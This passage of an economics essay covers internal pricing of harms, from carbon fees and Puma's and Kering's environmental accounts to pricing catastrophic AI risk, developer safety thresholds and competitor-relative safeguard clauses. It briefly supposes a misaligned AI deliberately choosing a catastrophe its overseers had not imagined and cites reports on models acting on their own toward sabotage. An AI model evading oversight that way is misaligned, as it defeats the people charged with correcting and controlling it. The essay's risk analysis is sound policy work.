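Charging real money makes the price harder to ignore, but it may also make owners and managers less willing to set a high one. Lyu and colleagues find that firms where shareholders have more power over electing directors set lower internal fees and trading prices. This is consistent with owners resisting a price that is actually charged, though the samples are small and the researchers tested many such relationships.

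An internal fee also stays inside the company, so new managers can return it to the divisions. A payment to an outsider is harder to undo. A firm that emits 100,000 tonnes a year could deposit $24.5m with an independent trustee, or $49 a tonne for five years of emissions. The trustee would return $49 for every tonne the firm avoided and spend the rest on cutting emissions elsewhere. A new chief executive couldn't cancel the arrangement, and would recover more of the deposit by continuing to cut emissions. Few boards would agree to it, because shareholders would lose $49 on every tonne the firm still emitted.

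Control by the board is cheaper but weaker. Lyu and colleagues find that the shift of capital away from high-return divisions is stronger at firms with small boards, which may be better at making managers follow a policy. Firms with stronger sustainability committees set slightly higher prices, by about $1.75 a tonne for every ten points on a 100-point score. A board that adopts a price can repeal it at its next meeting. If the price were written into the company's charter, shareholders would usually have to approve any change, but a bidder could still buy enough shares to win that vote.

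A board could more easily take control of exceptions to the price. ExxonMobil let local planners decide which carbon costs suited their projects, and Tillerson testified that the company did so deliberately, to get the best estimate for each place. That is sensible if the aim is to forecast the law. A board that wants the price to bind could instead require its own approval for every exception, and publish how many it grants and how many tonnes of emissions they cover.

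## Pricing water, pollution and other harms

Carbon dioxide is unusually easy to price, because a tonne does the same damage wherever a firm emits it. Companies have also put money values on water use, air pollution, waste and damage to land. Most of these values appear in accounts of the harm a firm did in the previous year. Using them as prices is more demanding, because a manager has to apply them before choosing what to build or buy.

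### Puma's account for 2010

The sportswear company Puma published the first environmental profit and loss account, an estimate in euros of the damage that a firm and its suppliers do to the environment in a year. PUMA (2011) put the total for 2010 at €145m. Greenhouse gases and water use accounted for about €47m each, land use for €37m, air pollution for €11m and waste for €3m.

Puma's own offices, shops and warehouses caused only €8m of the damage. Suppliers caused the other €137m, or 94%, which an account of Puma's own sites alone would have missed. More than half of the total, €83m, came from producing raw materials such as leather, cotton and rubber.

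Kering's *Environmental Profit & Loss Account* (2019), a presentation by the luxury group that used to own Puma, describes the method as a physical footprint multiplied by a valuation. If $q_{hj}$ is the amount of harm *h* in place *j*, and $v_{hj}$ is the damage per unit there, the total is

$$\sum_h\sum_j q_{hj}\,v_{hj}$$

The difficult part is estimating $v_{hj}$. For phosphorus in waste water, an analyst starts with the kilograms released and estimates how much stays in the local fresh water, where it feeds algae. The analyst then estimates how the algae affect people who fish, swim or drink there, and puts a money value on those effects. For land, the analyst starts with the number of hectares, estimates which natural services were lost, such as clean water or pollination, and then estimates what they were worth. Puma's reported figures for waste, about 35,000 tonnes and €3m of damage,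 imply a value of about €86 a tonne.

Puma said the €145m would not affect its net earnings, but it did affect hiring. The company added five environmental and social auditors to a team of 13 and began recruiting a chemical engineer to look for more sustainable materials. Its parent hired an energy specialist and someone to develop standards for buying cotton and rubber. BBC's *Puma first to publish environmental impact costs* reports that Puma also promised action on outsourced processes such as embroidery and printing.

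These responses were real but didn't match the account very well. Puma concentrated on its own sites and direct suppliers, which together caused €21m of the €145m, because it had little control over suppliers further up the chain. Leather was the largest cause of damage to land, but the new standards covered cotton and rubber. Puma didn't name any shoe it redesigned or material it stopped buying because of the figures.

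### What Kering does with its account

Kering, then called PPR, extended the method to all its brands. Its first group account covered 2013. Sustainable Brands' *Kering Releases EP&L Methodology to Encourage Wider Adoption of Natural Capital Accounting* reports that Kering published the account with a seven-step method so that other companies could produce their own. FashionNetwork's *Kering reveals its environmental impact in 2014* (2015) puts the group's total environmental impact for 2014 at €793m, up 2.2%, while revenue grew 4.5%.

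Kering later reported progress mainly as damage per euro of revenue, which Kering's *2023 Financial Document* says fell by 58% between 2015 and 2023. Total damage would still have risen if revenue had grown more than 2.4-fold over that period. The method has also changed. Boucheron, one of Kering's jewellery brands, says it met its target of a 40% cut by 2021 under the old method, but has since set new goals because Kering's reporting changed so much after 2023. When a firm revises its valuations, the total can change by millions of euros even if the physical harm stays the same.

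Kering says in its annual filing, the *Document d'enregistrement universel 2024* (2025), that the account has steered its brands towards lower-impact materials, though the section on carbon pricing gives no example. The emissions figures don't show whether it has. Kering's greenhouse gas emissions fell by 15% in 2024, but lower sales probably explain most of the drop, since revenue fell by 12% and emissions per euro of revenue fell by only about 4%.

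The same filing shows that a firm can publish the damage from its emissions for years without charging its own projects for them. Kering has put a money value on its emissions since 2015, using the social cost of carbon. Nearly ten years later, it was still considering whether to adopt an internal carbon price for investment decisions and expected to keep studying the question in 2025.

Each Kering brand pays an internal fee toward the group's yearly spending on emissions cuts, in proportion to its share of the group's emissions. This fee replaced a charge for carbon credits, which Kering has mostly stopped buying. It cancelled credits for 2.1 million tonnes in 2023 and used about 42,000 tonnes' worth in 2024.

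The level of this fee depends on Kering's budget and has nothing to do with the damage. Suppose the group spends €20m and emits 2 million tonnes, so that brands pay an average of €10 a tonne. If a brand with a share *s* of the emissions cuts one tonne, the budget stays the same and the other brands pay more. The brand therefore saves only

$$10\,(1-s)$$

euros, which is €6 for a brand with 40% of the emissions. The biggest emitter has the weakest incentive to cut. Kering could fix this by announcing a rate per tonne in advance and letting the budget vary.

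Kering still uses the account. GreenTech Lead's *Kering Cuts Carbon Emissions by 34%*, an article on the company's report for 2025, says that raw-material suppliers cause 45% of its greenhouse gas emissions, 50% of its water use and 90% of its impact on land. Kering aims to reduce its dependence on animal leather by 30% by 2028. The damage attributed to raw materials would support that decision, but so would a shortage of good hides or a change in fashion.

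### Why water needs many prices

A factory's water bill rarely includes what other people lose when a river runs low. The tariff usually covers only the cost of pumping, treating and piping the water, and often not all of that. Water still looks easier to price than land, since most factories already have a meter and a bill.

Suppose a factory in a dry valley pays $0.50 for a cubic metre of water, which is the cost of supplying it. Each cubic metre that evaporates from the factory's cooling towers also costs farmers downstream $2 in lost crops, so the full cost is $2.50. If a different cooling system would save water at $1.50 a cubic metre, the factory should install it, but a manager who considers only the water bill would reject it.

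A second factory in a rainy region pays the same tariff, but its water use costs its neighbours only $0.10 a cubic metre. The full cost is $0.60, so the new cooling system would be a waste of money. If head office set a single price for both factories at the average, $1.55, both would install it. Using different prices at different sites makes carbon cuts more expensive than they need to be, but with water a single price has that effect.

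The firm also has to charge for the right quantity. A factory might take 100,000 cubic metres from a river and return 70,000 of them clean, so that people downstream lose 30,000. If it starts reusing water, it might take 60,000 and return 30,000. Its withdrawals have fallen by 40%, but people downstream still lose the same amount.

Water shortages can also hurt the firm itself. Kering warns that severe droughts could force tanneries to close or move. If a plant uses 100,000 cubic metres of water a year and expects to lose $50,000 a year to drought closures, the expected loss is $0.50 per cubic metre. Adding that amount to the internal price makes sense only if using less water would make closures rarer or shorter. If the plant is a small user of a reservoir shared by the whole valley, saving water might achieve almost nothing, and the plant would do better to build a storage tank.

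Puma's account shows how much damage water bills can leave out. According to the BBC, the company valued the damage from its water use in 2010 at €47.4m, slightly more than the damage from its greenhouse gases.

GreenTech Lead reports that Kering has committed to reduce water withdrawals by 21% at its own sites and important suppliers' factories in highly stressed river basins. Limiting the quantity withdrawn avoids having to value a cubic metre of water in each basin. But a factory could meet the target by reusing water and still leave people downstream no better off if it also returned less to the river.

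### Damage as a share of profit

Outsiders can calculate the damage a firm does without its help. *Mandatory Disclosure Would Reveal Corporate Carbon Damages* (Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer, 2023) does this for about 15,000 listed companies. It multiplies each firm's direct emissions by $190 a tonne, which was then the US government's estimate of the damage, and divides the result by the firm's operating profit or its sales. Most of the emissions figures are estimates by a data company, because most firms don't report their own.

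On average, companies' carbon damage came to 44% of operating profit and 3.1% of revenue. A few very heavy emitters raise the average, and the median is only 3.6% of profit (University of Mannheim, 2023). Four industries (utilities, materials, energy and transport) caused 89% of the damage. *What might disclosure rules reveal about corporate carbon damages*, the authors' summary, gives averages ranging from 21.7% of profit in the United Kingdom to 129.6% in Russia.

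Firms in the same industry also differ widely. Among railways that run on diesel, damage was 14.7% of profit at the cleaner end and 31% at the dirtier end. Greenstone and colleagues calculate that if every firm above its industry's median came down to the median, total direct emissions would fall by 70%. They hope that publishing the comparison would push firms in that direction. The 70% figure shows how much firms differ, but it's a poor guide to what disclosure would achieve. A coal-burning utility can reach the median only by replacing its power stations or by becoming more profitable, which lowers its ratio of damage to profit without cutting emissions.

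Counting only direct emissions greatly reduces the damage attributed to a company like Kering. Its direct emissions were about 31,000 tonnes in 2024, which at $190 a tonne is $5.9m of damage, or 0.2% of its operating profit. Its full footprint, including suppliers and customers, was about 2.16 million tonnes, which is $410m of damage, or roughly 15% of profit. Counting direct emissions is the right way to get a total for all companies, because otherwise the same tonne would appear in the accounts of the farm, the tannery and the handbag brand, but it is a bad way to judge an individual company that pays others to do its polluting.

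Greenstone and colleagues acknowledge that they can't use their data to divide responsibility between firms and customers. The economist Paul Romer gave Associated Press (2023) an example from his move from New York to Boston. The van's emissions counted towards the moving company's damage, but those from his car, in which he took some of the books, did not. If people used the figures to punish the moving company and it closed, he would drive everything himself and emissions would be no lower. A charge on fuel would avoid this problem because both drivers would pay it.

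George Serafeim and colleagues at Harvard Business School went further with impact-weighted accounts, which also put a money value on a company's effects on its workers and customers. In 2020 they compared companies' environmental damage with their profit before interest, tax and depreciation. Of 1,694 companies that made such a profit in 2018, 252 caused environmental damage worth more than that profit. The International Foundation for Valuing Impacts, a separate body, has since begun developing common methods.

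Critics of all these calculations dispute the valuations, but this objection weakens some accounts more than others. If Greenstone and colleagues had used $130 a tonne, their 44% figure would have been 30%, and at $360 it would have been 83%. The ranking of companies would have stayed the same, because every firm's emissions are multiplied by the same number, so an investor can identify the dirtiest railway without knowing the social cost of carbon.

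That stops being true once an account adds different harms together. Take two made-up firms and value water at $1 a cubic metre.

| Firm | Carbon (tonnes) | Water (cubic metres) | Damage at $50 a tonne | Damage at $210 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 | 100,000 | $150,000 | $310,000 |
| Q | 2,000 | 20,000 | $120,000 | $440,000 |

P's estimated damage is greater than Q's at the lower carbon price but smaller at the higher one. This dependence on the chosen prices affects impact-weighted accounts more than environmental ones, because impact-weighted accounts also have to weigh pollution against wages and the benefits of products. A company that poisons a river could still show a net benefit because it pays its staff well, and the people who drink from the river might reasonably object to offsetting the harm to them against those wages.

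### What a harm has to be like

These cases suggest four conditions a harm should meet before a firm can price it well. Carbon meets most of them, which is probably why internal prices are much more common for carbon than for anything else.

Someone has to be able to measure the harm, because a price on an estimate can reward the wrong thing. If a brand estimates its leather suppliers' emissions from an industry average, a farmer who halves his emissions doesn't change the brand's bill, and the brand can reduce it only by buying less leather. Kering is updating its figures to distinguish conventional, organic and regenerative farming, which should help. In 2024, it calculated 71% of its value-chain emissions from data that suppliers and other partners provided.

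Each unit of the harm should also do roughly the same damage, as each tonne of carbon does at the scale of any one firm. Water doesn't meet this condition, because the first cubic metre taken from a full river may harm nobody and the last one kills the fish. A firm can use a different price for each basin, but near a threshold like that it's safer to cap the amount withdrawn.

A firm can more easily find out whether its price is wrong when the harm happens often. A factory emits every day, so managers can see within a year or two whether a charge has changed anything. A mining company with 20 waste dams, each with a 1% chance of collapsing in any year, has a 13% chance of seeing no collapse in ten years. If the true risk were 0.5%, that chance would be 37%. The company would therefore learn very little about which figure to use from ten years without a collapse. A firm would have even less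 to learn from if the harm could happen only once, such as a catastrophe caused by AI.

The last condition is that people don't disagree wildly about what the harm costs. EPA's estimates for carbon differ almost threefold, but the cleaner Plant B is a better choice than Plant A under all of them. If the estimates ran from $3 to $3,000, a manager could justify either plant and would probably choose the cheaper one.

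## How a price on catastrophic AI risk would be calculated

Catastrophic AI risk, the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death or comparable harm, meets few of these conditions. A developer can still calculate a price for it. The price of a decision is

$$(p_1-p_0)\times L\times\lambda$$

where $p_1$ is the chance of a catastrophe if the developer goes ahead, $p_0$ is the chance if it doesn't, and *L* is the loss in dollars. As in the shareholder argument, λ is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the firm gives to other people's losses.

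US agencies value a life at around $10m or more when they set safety policy, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). At $10m per life, an event that kills a million people is a $10 trillion loss, before counting injuries or economic damage. The table gives the price at λ = 1.

| Added chance of the event | One million deaths | Death of all 8.2 billion people |
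|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $10m | $82bn |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1bn | $8.2 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $100bn | $820 trillion |

The price includes only the probability of catastrophe that the release adds, $p_1 - p_0$. If a rival would release an equally dangerous model anyway, $p_0$ is nearly as high as $p_1$ and the price is close to zero, just as leakage lowers the value of cutting a tonne of carbon. The discount rate changes the carbon figure almost threefold but has little effect here, because a loss ten years away is valued at 86% of its full amount at a 1.5% rate and 78% at 2.5%.

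### What would carry the charge

A firm applies a carbon price to tonnes of emissions, which it can count. An AI developer has no direct measure of the probability of a catastrophe, so it has to attach the charge to something it can observe, such as a training run, a release or a month of internal use.

Training runs are easy to count, and the computing power they use is easy to measure. But the developer doesn't yet know what the finished model will be able to do, and computing power is a poor measure of danger because safety tests use it too. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) shows that the effect of a tax on data centres depends on what is taxed. A tax on electricity encourages companies to use less of it, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages steadier demand. A charge on computing power would similarly encourage smaller training runs, which aren't necessarily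 safer.

A flat fee per run also charges the same amount for unequal risks. In an online discussion of a similar charge, Lester pointed out that a thousand motorists do a thousand times the harm of one, whereas the first company to train a more capable model adds more risk than later companies that train similar ones. The first company probably does add more risk on average, though a later one with careless security could add more.

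A charge on releases doesn't cover models that a developer keeps for itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, didn't plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than its top released one. A monthly charge on internal use would cover such a model. But it wouldn't cover customers' use of a model after release, and it would stop when the developer retired the model, even if thieves had copied it.

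It is probably best to charge at every stage, but only for the risk that stage adds. Suppose that storing a finished model adds one chance in a million of a million deaths, because someone could steal it. A year of internal use adds three chances in a million, and a release adds six. The charges are $10m for training, $2.5m for each month of internal use and $60m for the release. A manager deciding whether to train the model should count all of these charges, much as a cement company should count a carbon tax that begins in year six.

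The charge could also be based on revenue. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) proposes a tax equal to revenue multiplied by the model's degree of misalignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the tax on a perfectly misaligned AI would take all of its revenue. This makes the charge affordable, but a company would owe nothing on a model that earns no revenue, such as one used only internally, however dangerous it was.

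### When everyone could die

If each death is valued at $10m, the deaths of 8.2 billion people are a loss of $82,000 trillion, several hundred times what the world produces in a year. Nobody could pay that, but the price of a small added risk is easier to make sense of. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction exposes everyone alive to a one-in-a-million chance of death. Avoiding it is worth $10 to each person, or $82bn in total.

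The calculation becomes unreliable as the risk grows, because the value of a statistical life is estimated from what people pay to avoid small risks. A value of $10m a life implies that someone would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). It also implies that they would pay $5m to avoid a 50% chance, which is more than most people earn in a lifetime. People would therefore not actually pay the $820 trillion in the table.

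The $10m is also an American figure. If the worldwide average were $2m, the price of a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would fall from $82bn to $16.4bn.

Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, which a count of deaths leaves out. People disagree deeply about how much that matters, but a developer can justify a high price without settling the question. Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without relying on the value of future generations.

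### How much Jones would spend

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much a society should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. In his main case, he assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He also assumes that people care only about their own lives, which are worth $10m each, or about 180 years of average consumption.

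On these assumptions, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with other values, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33% of the runs, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

The figure of 15.8% of GDP a year doesn't follow from Jones's assumptions. Over ten years, that spending would cost about $134,000 per person, while cutting the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 at $10m a life. Even eliminating all the removable risk, which is half the total, would be worth only $50,000, or about 6% of GDP a year over the same period. The equations appear to compare ten years of spending with the loss of only one year's consumption.

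Correcting this cuts the estimated return on spending to about a tenth. The first dollar then buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so in the main case society should spend nothing. If society also values one future generation as large as the present one, Jones's own figure rises to 29.5% of GDP and the corrected figure to about 5%.

Jones's larger figures are still about right for anyone who thinks the risk is much higher than 1%. With the correction, a 10% risk gives 15.8%, and a 5% risk gives 8.3%, which is Jones's figure for a 0.5% risk. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

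Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that even a 1% risk justifies action that is "economically large and meaningful". That could be true if the first safety measures work much better than his model assumes. If spending 0.1% of one year's GDP, or $85 a person, removed 1% of the removable risk, the benefit would be worth $500 a person. A developer can calculate its price without knowing how well safety spending works, but needs to know that before deciding what to buy.

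### Asking underwriters

The probability of a catastrophe is harder to estimate than the loss. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes estimating it by dividing the work between two groups. One group writes detailed stories about catastrophes that haven't happened, and the other, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates how often each would happen and how much damage it would do. Multiplying the frequency by the damage gives an expected loss per year. For example, a scenario that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $10 trillion has an expected loss of $1bn a year. The groups then repeat the exercise with new stories and add up the results.

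A US government terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. It asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with 100 pounds of TNT and a stated amount of radioactive caesium. They didn't have to estimate how likely such an attack was, so the programme is a precedent only for estimating losses, which is the easier half of the job.

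Carpenter and colleagues keep the groups separate because people who have just invented a frightening story may overestimate its probability. Underwriters can read the same story and judge it extremely unlikely. If they are frightened too, a single inflated estimate could trigger a ban, especially in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it.

The paper shows mathematically that an analyst who doesn't do this exercise will underestimate the expected loss. If the imagined scenarios add up to $1bn a year and the analyst counts only a fifth of that, the estimate is $800m too low. But the $800m is the gap from the underwriters' estimate, which could itself be wrong. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the estimate against reality until a catastrophe happens. The total also leaves out scenarios nobody has imagined, and a misaligned AI might deliberately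 choose one its overseers hadn't thought of.

To price a release, the underwriters would have to estimate the yearly chance of each scenario twice, with the model released and without it. If they put the chance at 10 in 100,000 without the release and 11 in 100,000 with it, the price would depend on a difference of 1 in 100,000 between two guesses. A small inconsistency between the guesses could double the price or reduce it to zero.

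### Adding up the steps

Quantitative risk models divide a catastrophe into steps that experts may find easier to judge. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025) models AI-assisted hacking by estimating how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely they are to succeed at each step and how much harm they do. Experts then judge how these numbers change as AI models score higher on tests of hacking ability.

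The procedure comes from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray et al., 2025). Experts first estimate alone, then discuss and revise their estimates, and the researchers combine the revised figures. This takes a lot of work, as Barrett and colleagues' study with nine cybersecurity experts shows. One ransomware model alone required 50 estimates from each expert, for ten factors at five levels of AI ability. The researchers reduced the number by not asking about factors that were already at least 85% likely.

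Small errors multiply in such a model. If a catastrophe requires five steps and each has a 10% chance of success, the overall chance is 1 in 100,000, and the price for a million deaths is $100m. If the true chance at each step is 20%, the overall chance is 32 times higher and the price is $3.2bn.

Assuming that the steps are independent can cause an even larger error. Suppose two safeguards each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, both fail 1 time in 10,000, and the price is $1bn. If the same flaw defeats both, they fail together 1 time in 100, and the price is $100bn. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current models assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified. A model with ten factors has 45 pairs that could be related.

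Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no agreement on the best current method, although the EU's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" methods. Tests of AI models show whether a dangerous ability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it. Records of past attacks often lack information on whether AI helped. As more attackers use AI, researchers will also find it harder to tell how much damage those attackers would have done without it.

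*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends starting from expert judgment and updating it as evidence arrives. This works well for evidence such as new test results, but years without a catastrophe are as uninformative here as they are for the mining company's dams. If someone starts out thinking that yearly risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are equally likely, ten years without a catastrophe should lower the probability they give the higher figure only from 50% to 47.5%. The price of risking a million deaths would fall only from about $50bn to $48bn a year.

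### What insurers and developers report

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so its premiums could be more trustworthy than survey estimates. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that compulsory catastrophe insurance for frontier developers would push insurers to invest much more in modelling how a disaster could happen. According to the paper, premiums would probably be high but affordable for the biggest developers.

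An insurance premium would be much too low to serve as the price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers can bear losses up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and calls larger societal risks all but uninsurable. If an insurer covers the first $30bn of a $10 trillion loss that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening, its expected payout is $3m, while the full price is $1bn. A developer could instead subtract the insurer's costs and profit from the premium, divide the rest by the $30bn of cover to get the probability, and multiply that by the full loss. The result would be too high if the policy also covered smaller disasters, which are presumably more common.

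No insurer would survive human extinction to pay claims. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same point about legal liability and suggests charges that apply before a catastrophe, such as money held in escrow. An internal price also applies beforehand, which is an advantage over lawsuits because nobody could sue after extinction.

Developers also publish their own risk assessments, but often in words rather than numbers. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues) called the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in February 2026. According to Axios, by August it had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

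The formula requires a numerical probability, so ratings such as "very low" and "low" must first be converted to numbers. If "very low" means one in a million and "low" means 1 in 10,000, the change from "very low" to "low" raised the price for a million deaths from $10m to $1bn. If they mean 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500, it raised the price from $10bn to $20bn. The ratings may also understate the risk. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from AI automating research was very low, and concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support it.

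### How the spread changes the price

The survey estimates of 5% and 10% cover all AI, so a developer would have to work out how much of that risk comes from its own decision. If one release accounts for a thousandth of the total risk, the extinction price is $4.1 trillion if the total is 5%, $820bn if it is Jones's 1%, and $82bn if it is 0.1%. The thousandth is a guess as well, and nobody has a good method for estimating it.

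How a developer combines its experts' answers can matter more than which experts it asks. Suppose nine say that a release adds a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths, and one says the chance is 1 in 100. The median answer gives a price of $10m, while the average gives about $10bn. The average is the right choice if each expert is equally likely to be correct, since the formula uses an expected loss. But then a single pessimist sets almost the entire price, which gives the developer a strong reason not to consult that expert again.

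### A price or a limit

Even an accurate price would permit some decisions that many people would forbid. If a developer expects a release to earn $5bn and to add a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people, the price is $1bn and the release goes ahead. A board that would refuse that risk whatever the profit needs to set a limit on the risk itself.

Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out when each is better for a planner who doesn't know exactly what safety will cost. Under a price, the firm provides less safety when it turns out to be expensive, which saves money but makes the amount of safety unpredictable. A limit fixes the amount and lets the cost vary. The advantage of a price over a limit is approximately

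$$\Delta=\frac{\sigma^2}{2C''^2}\,(C''+B'')$$

where σ² is the variance of the planner's error about the cost of the next unit of safety. *C″* is how fast that cost rises with each unit, and *B″* is how fast the benefit of the next unit changes. *B″* is negative, because each further unit does less good. A price is better when the cost rises faster than the benefit falls.

Suppose the cost of the next unit rises by $1 with each unit provided, and the planner's estimate of that cost is typically off by $10. Under a price, the firm then provides about 10 units more or fewer than planned. Its freedom to adjust saves $50 on average compared with a limit. If the benefit of the next unit falls by 20 cents with each unit provided, the unpredictable quantity costs $10 on average, so the price is better by $40. If that benefit falls by $5 instead, the unpredictability costs $250 and the limit is better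 by $200.

Carbon is like the 20-cent case. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, explains that emissions over five or ten years are a tiny fraction of the carbon dioxide already in the air, so a slightly bigger or smaller cut barely changes the benefit of the next tonne. AI could be much more like the $5 case. If slightly weaker safeguards are enough to let someone carry out an attack that was previously beyond them, the damage climbs steeply past that point, and a small shortfall in safety is disastrous. Nobody has measured this curve for AI, but the possibility of a cliff is a good reason to prefer a limit. (The formula assumes smooth curves and small errors, so near a cliff it indicates which is better but not by how much.)

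Uncertainty about the damage doesn't by itself favour a price or a limit, because a planner who can't tell whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a million or one in 100 will set either one wrong. The uncertainty does matter if safety tends to be most expensive when it is most needed. That seems likely for AI, because holding back a more capable model sacrifices more revenue and also prevents more danger. A developer facing a price would then cut back on safety when the danger is greatest. In the 20-cent example, if the benefit of the next unit is $8 higher whenever its cost is $10 higher, the price's $40 advantage becomes a $40 disadvantage.

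Two of Weitzman's other points also favour a limit. A single price saves more when there are many independent producers, but there are only a few frontier developers and they use similar technology. A limit is also easier to enforce when an inspector can check whether something passes a test but can't measure it precisely. A developer can more easily check that a model refuses a set of dangerous requests than estimate the chance that it will cause a million deaths.

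Weitzman was sceptical of internal prices in general. He observed that companies almost never use them to allocate resources, and that Ford and General Motors had tried such schemes and dropped them. BP and Shell later tried and dropped their own carbon markets.

### Ranking safety measures below the limit

Weitzman (2018) notes that a price combined with limits on quantity does better than either alone. The limit would rule out the worst decisions, and the price would help the developer choose among safety measures for the decisions the limit allows. Unlike a limit alone, the price would also give the developer a reason to keep making a model safer after it meets the limit.

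Suppose a model has passed the limit and the developer is considering four further measures. The figures are made up.

| Measure | Cost | Chances in a million removed | Cost per chance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two more weeks of testing | $20m | 10 | $2m |
| Better protection against theft | $150m | 30 | $5m |
| Staff review of code the model writes | $400m | 20 | $20m |
| Three-month delay | $2bn | 50 | $40m |

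If the catastrophe would kill a million people, removing a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth $10m. The developer should pay for the testing and the theft protection, which together cost $170m and reduce the risk by 40 in a million. Spending the same amount on staff review would reduce it by only about nine in a million, assuming the company could buy part of the review.

The ranking is more reliable than the price. If every risk estimate is ten times too low, correcting them makes all four measures worth buying but doesn't change their order. A developer that doesn't trust its estimate of the total risk could therefore set a safety budget and spend it from the top of the list down. It would still choose badly if it misjudged some measures much more than others. It should also recalculate after each purchase, because one measure can change the value of another. Theft protection, for example,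 is worth less once the developer has decided to delay the model.

The ranking doesn't determine how much to spend. At λ = 0.1, each chance in a million is worth only $1m to the developer, so the developer would buy none of the four.

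## Whether AI developers would charge themselves

No frontier AI developer appears to put a money price on catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing such risk, doesn't contain one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers and lists nine elements that many of them share, none of which is a price. A developer could still be using a price privately, as ExxonMobil did with the project carbon costs in its confidential guide.

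Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The section on risks is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But companies write such sections to tell investors what could make their shares fall, and a warning needn't include a probability or a dollar figure. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else.

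### Thresholds instead of prices

Most developers rely on capability thresholds. If tests show that a model can do something dangerous, the developer must add certain safeguards before going further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it opens a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. OpenAI (2026) has since published a second framework on complying with new laws, but says that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation.

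Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Another covers AI that automates AI research, and one way to cross it is for Anthropic to see, or expect to see, this automation double the rate of progress.

A threshold acts like a price that jumps from zero to a level so high that no amount of revenue is supposed to justify a release without the safeguards. That suits a harm that rises sharply at some point, provided that the threshold is in the right place, but like any limit it gives a developer no reason to reduce risk more than it requires.

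Anthropic's policy has two provisions that come close to putting a price on risk. The company must explain in its regular risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, which requires some rate of exchange between the two, even an unstated one. It also promises a "significant effort" to match a rival's better safety measure, but only if it could do so at a cost similar to or lower than the rival's.

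### A price that falls when rivals are careless

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in some way to how risky their models were relative to rivals'. OpenAI's clause is one of the most explicit. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. According to Fortune (2025), the company would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Its earlier policy ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

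Such a clause has the same effect as the price formula in the previous section, which bases the charge on how much risk a release adds. Suppose two developers can each pay $15m for a safeguard. If one releases a model without it, the chance of an attack that kills a million people rises by 4 in a million. If both do, it rises by only 5 in a million, because an attacker needs just one such model. At $10m a life, the charge is $40m for the first release without the safeguard and $10m for the second.

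| Who keeps the safeguard | Cost of safeguards | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both developers | $30m | $0 | $30m |
| One developer | $15m | $40m | $55m |
| Neither | $0 | $50m | $50m |

A developer that counts the harm in full will keep the safeguard as long as its rival does. Once the rival drops it, doing the same adds only $10m of harm and saves $15m, so a rational developer drops it too. At that point this is even the right decision, since it cuts the total cost from $55m to $50m. But the total would have been $30m if both had kept the safeguard, and an internal price did not prevent them from dropping it.

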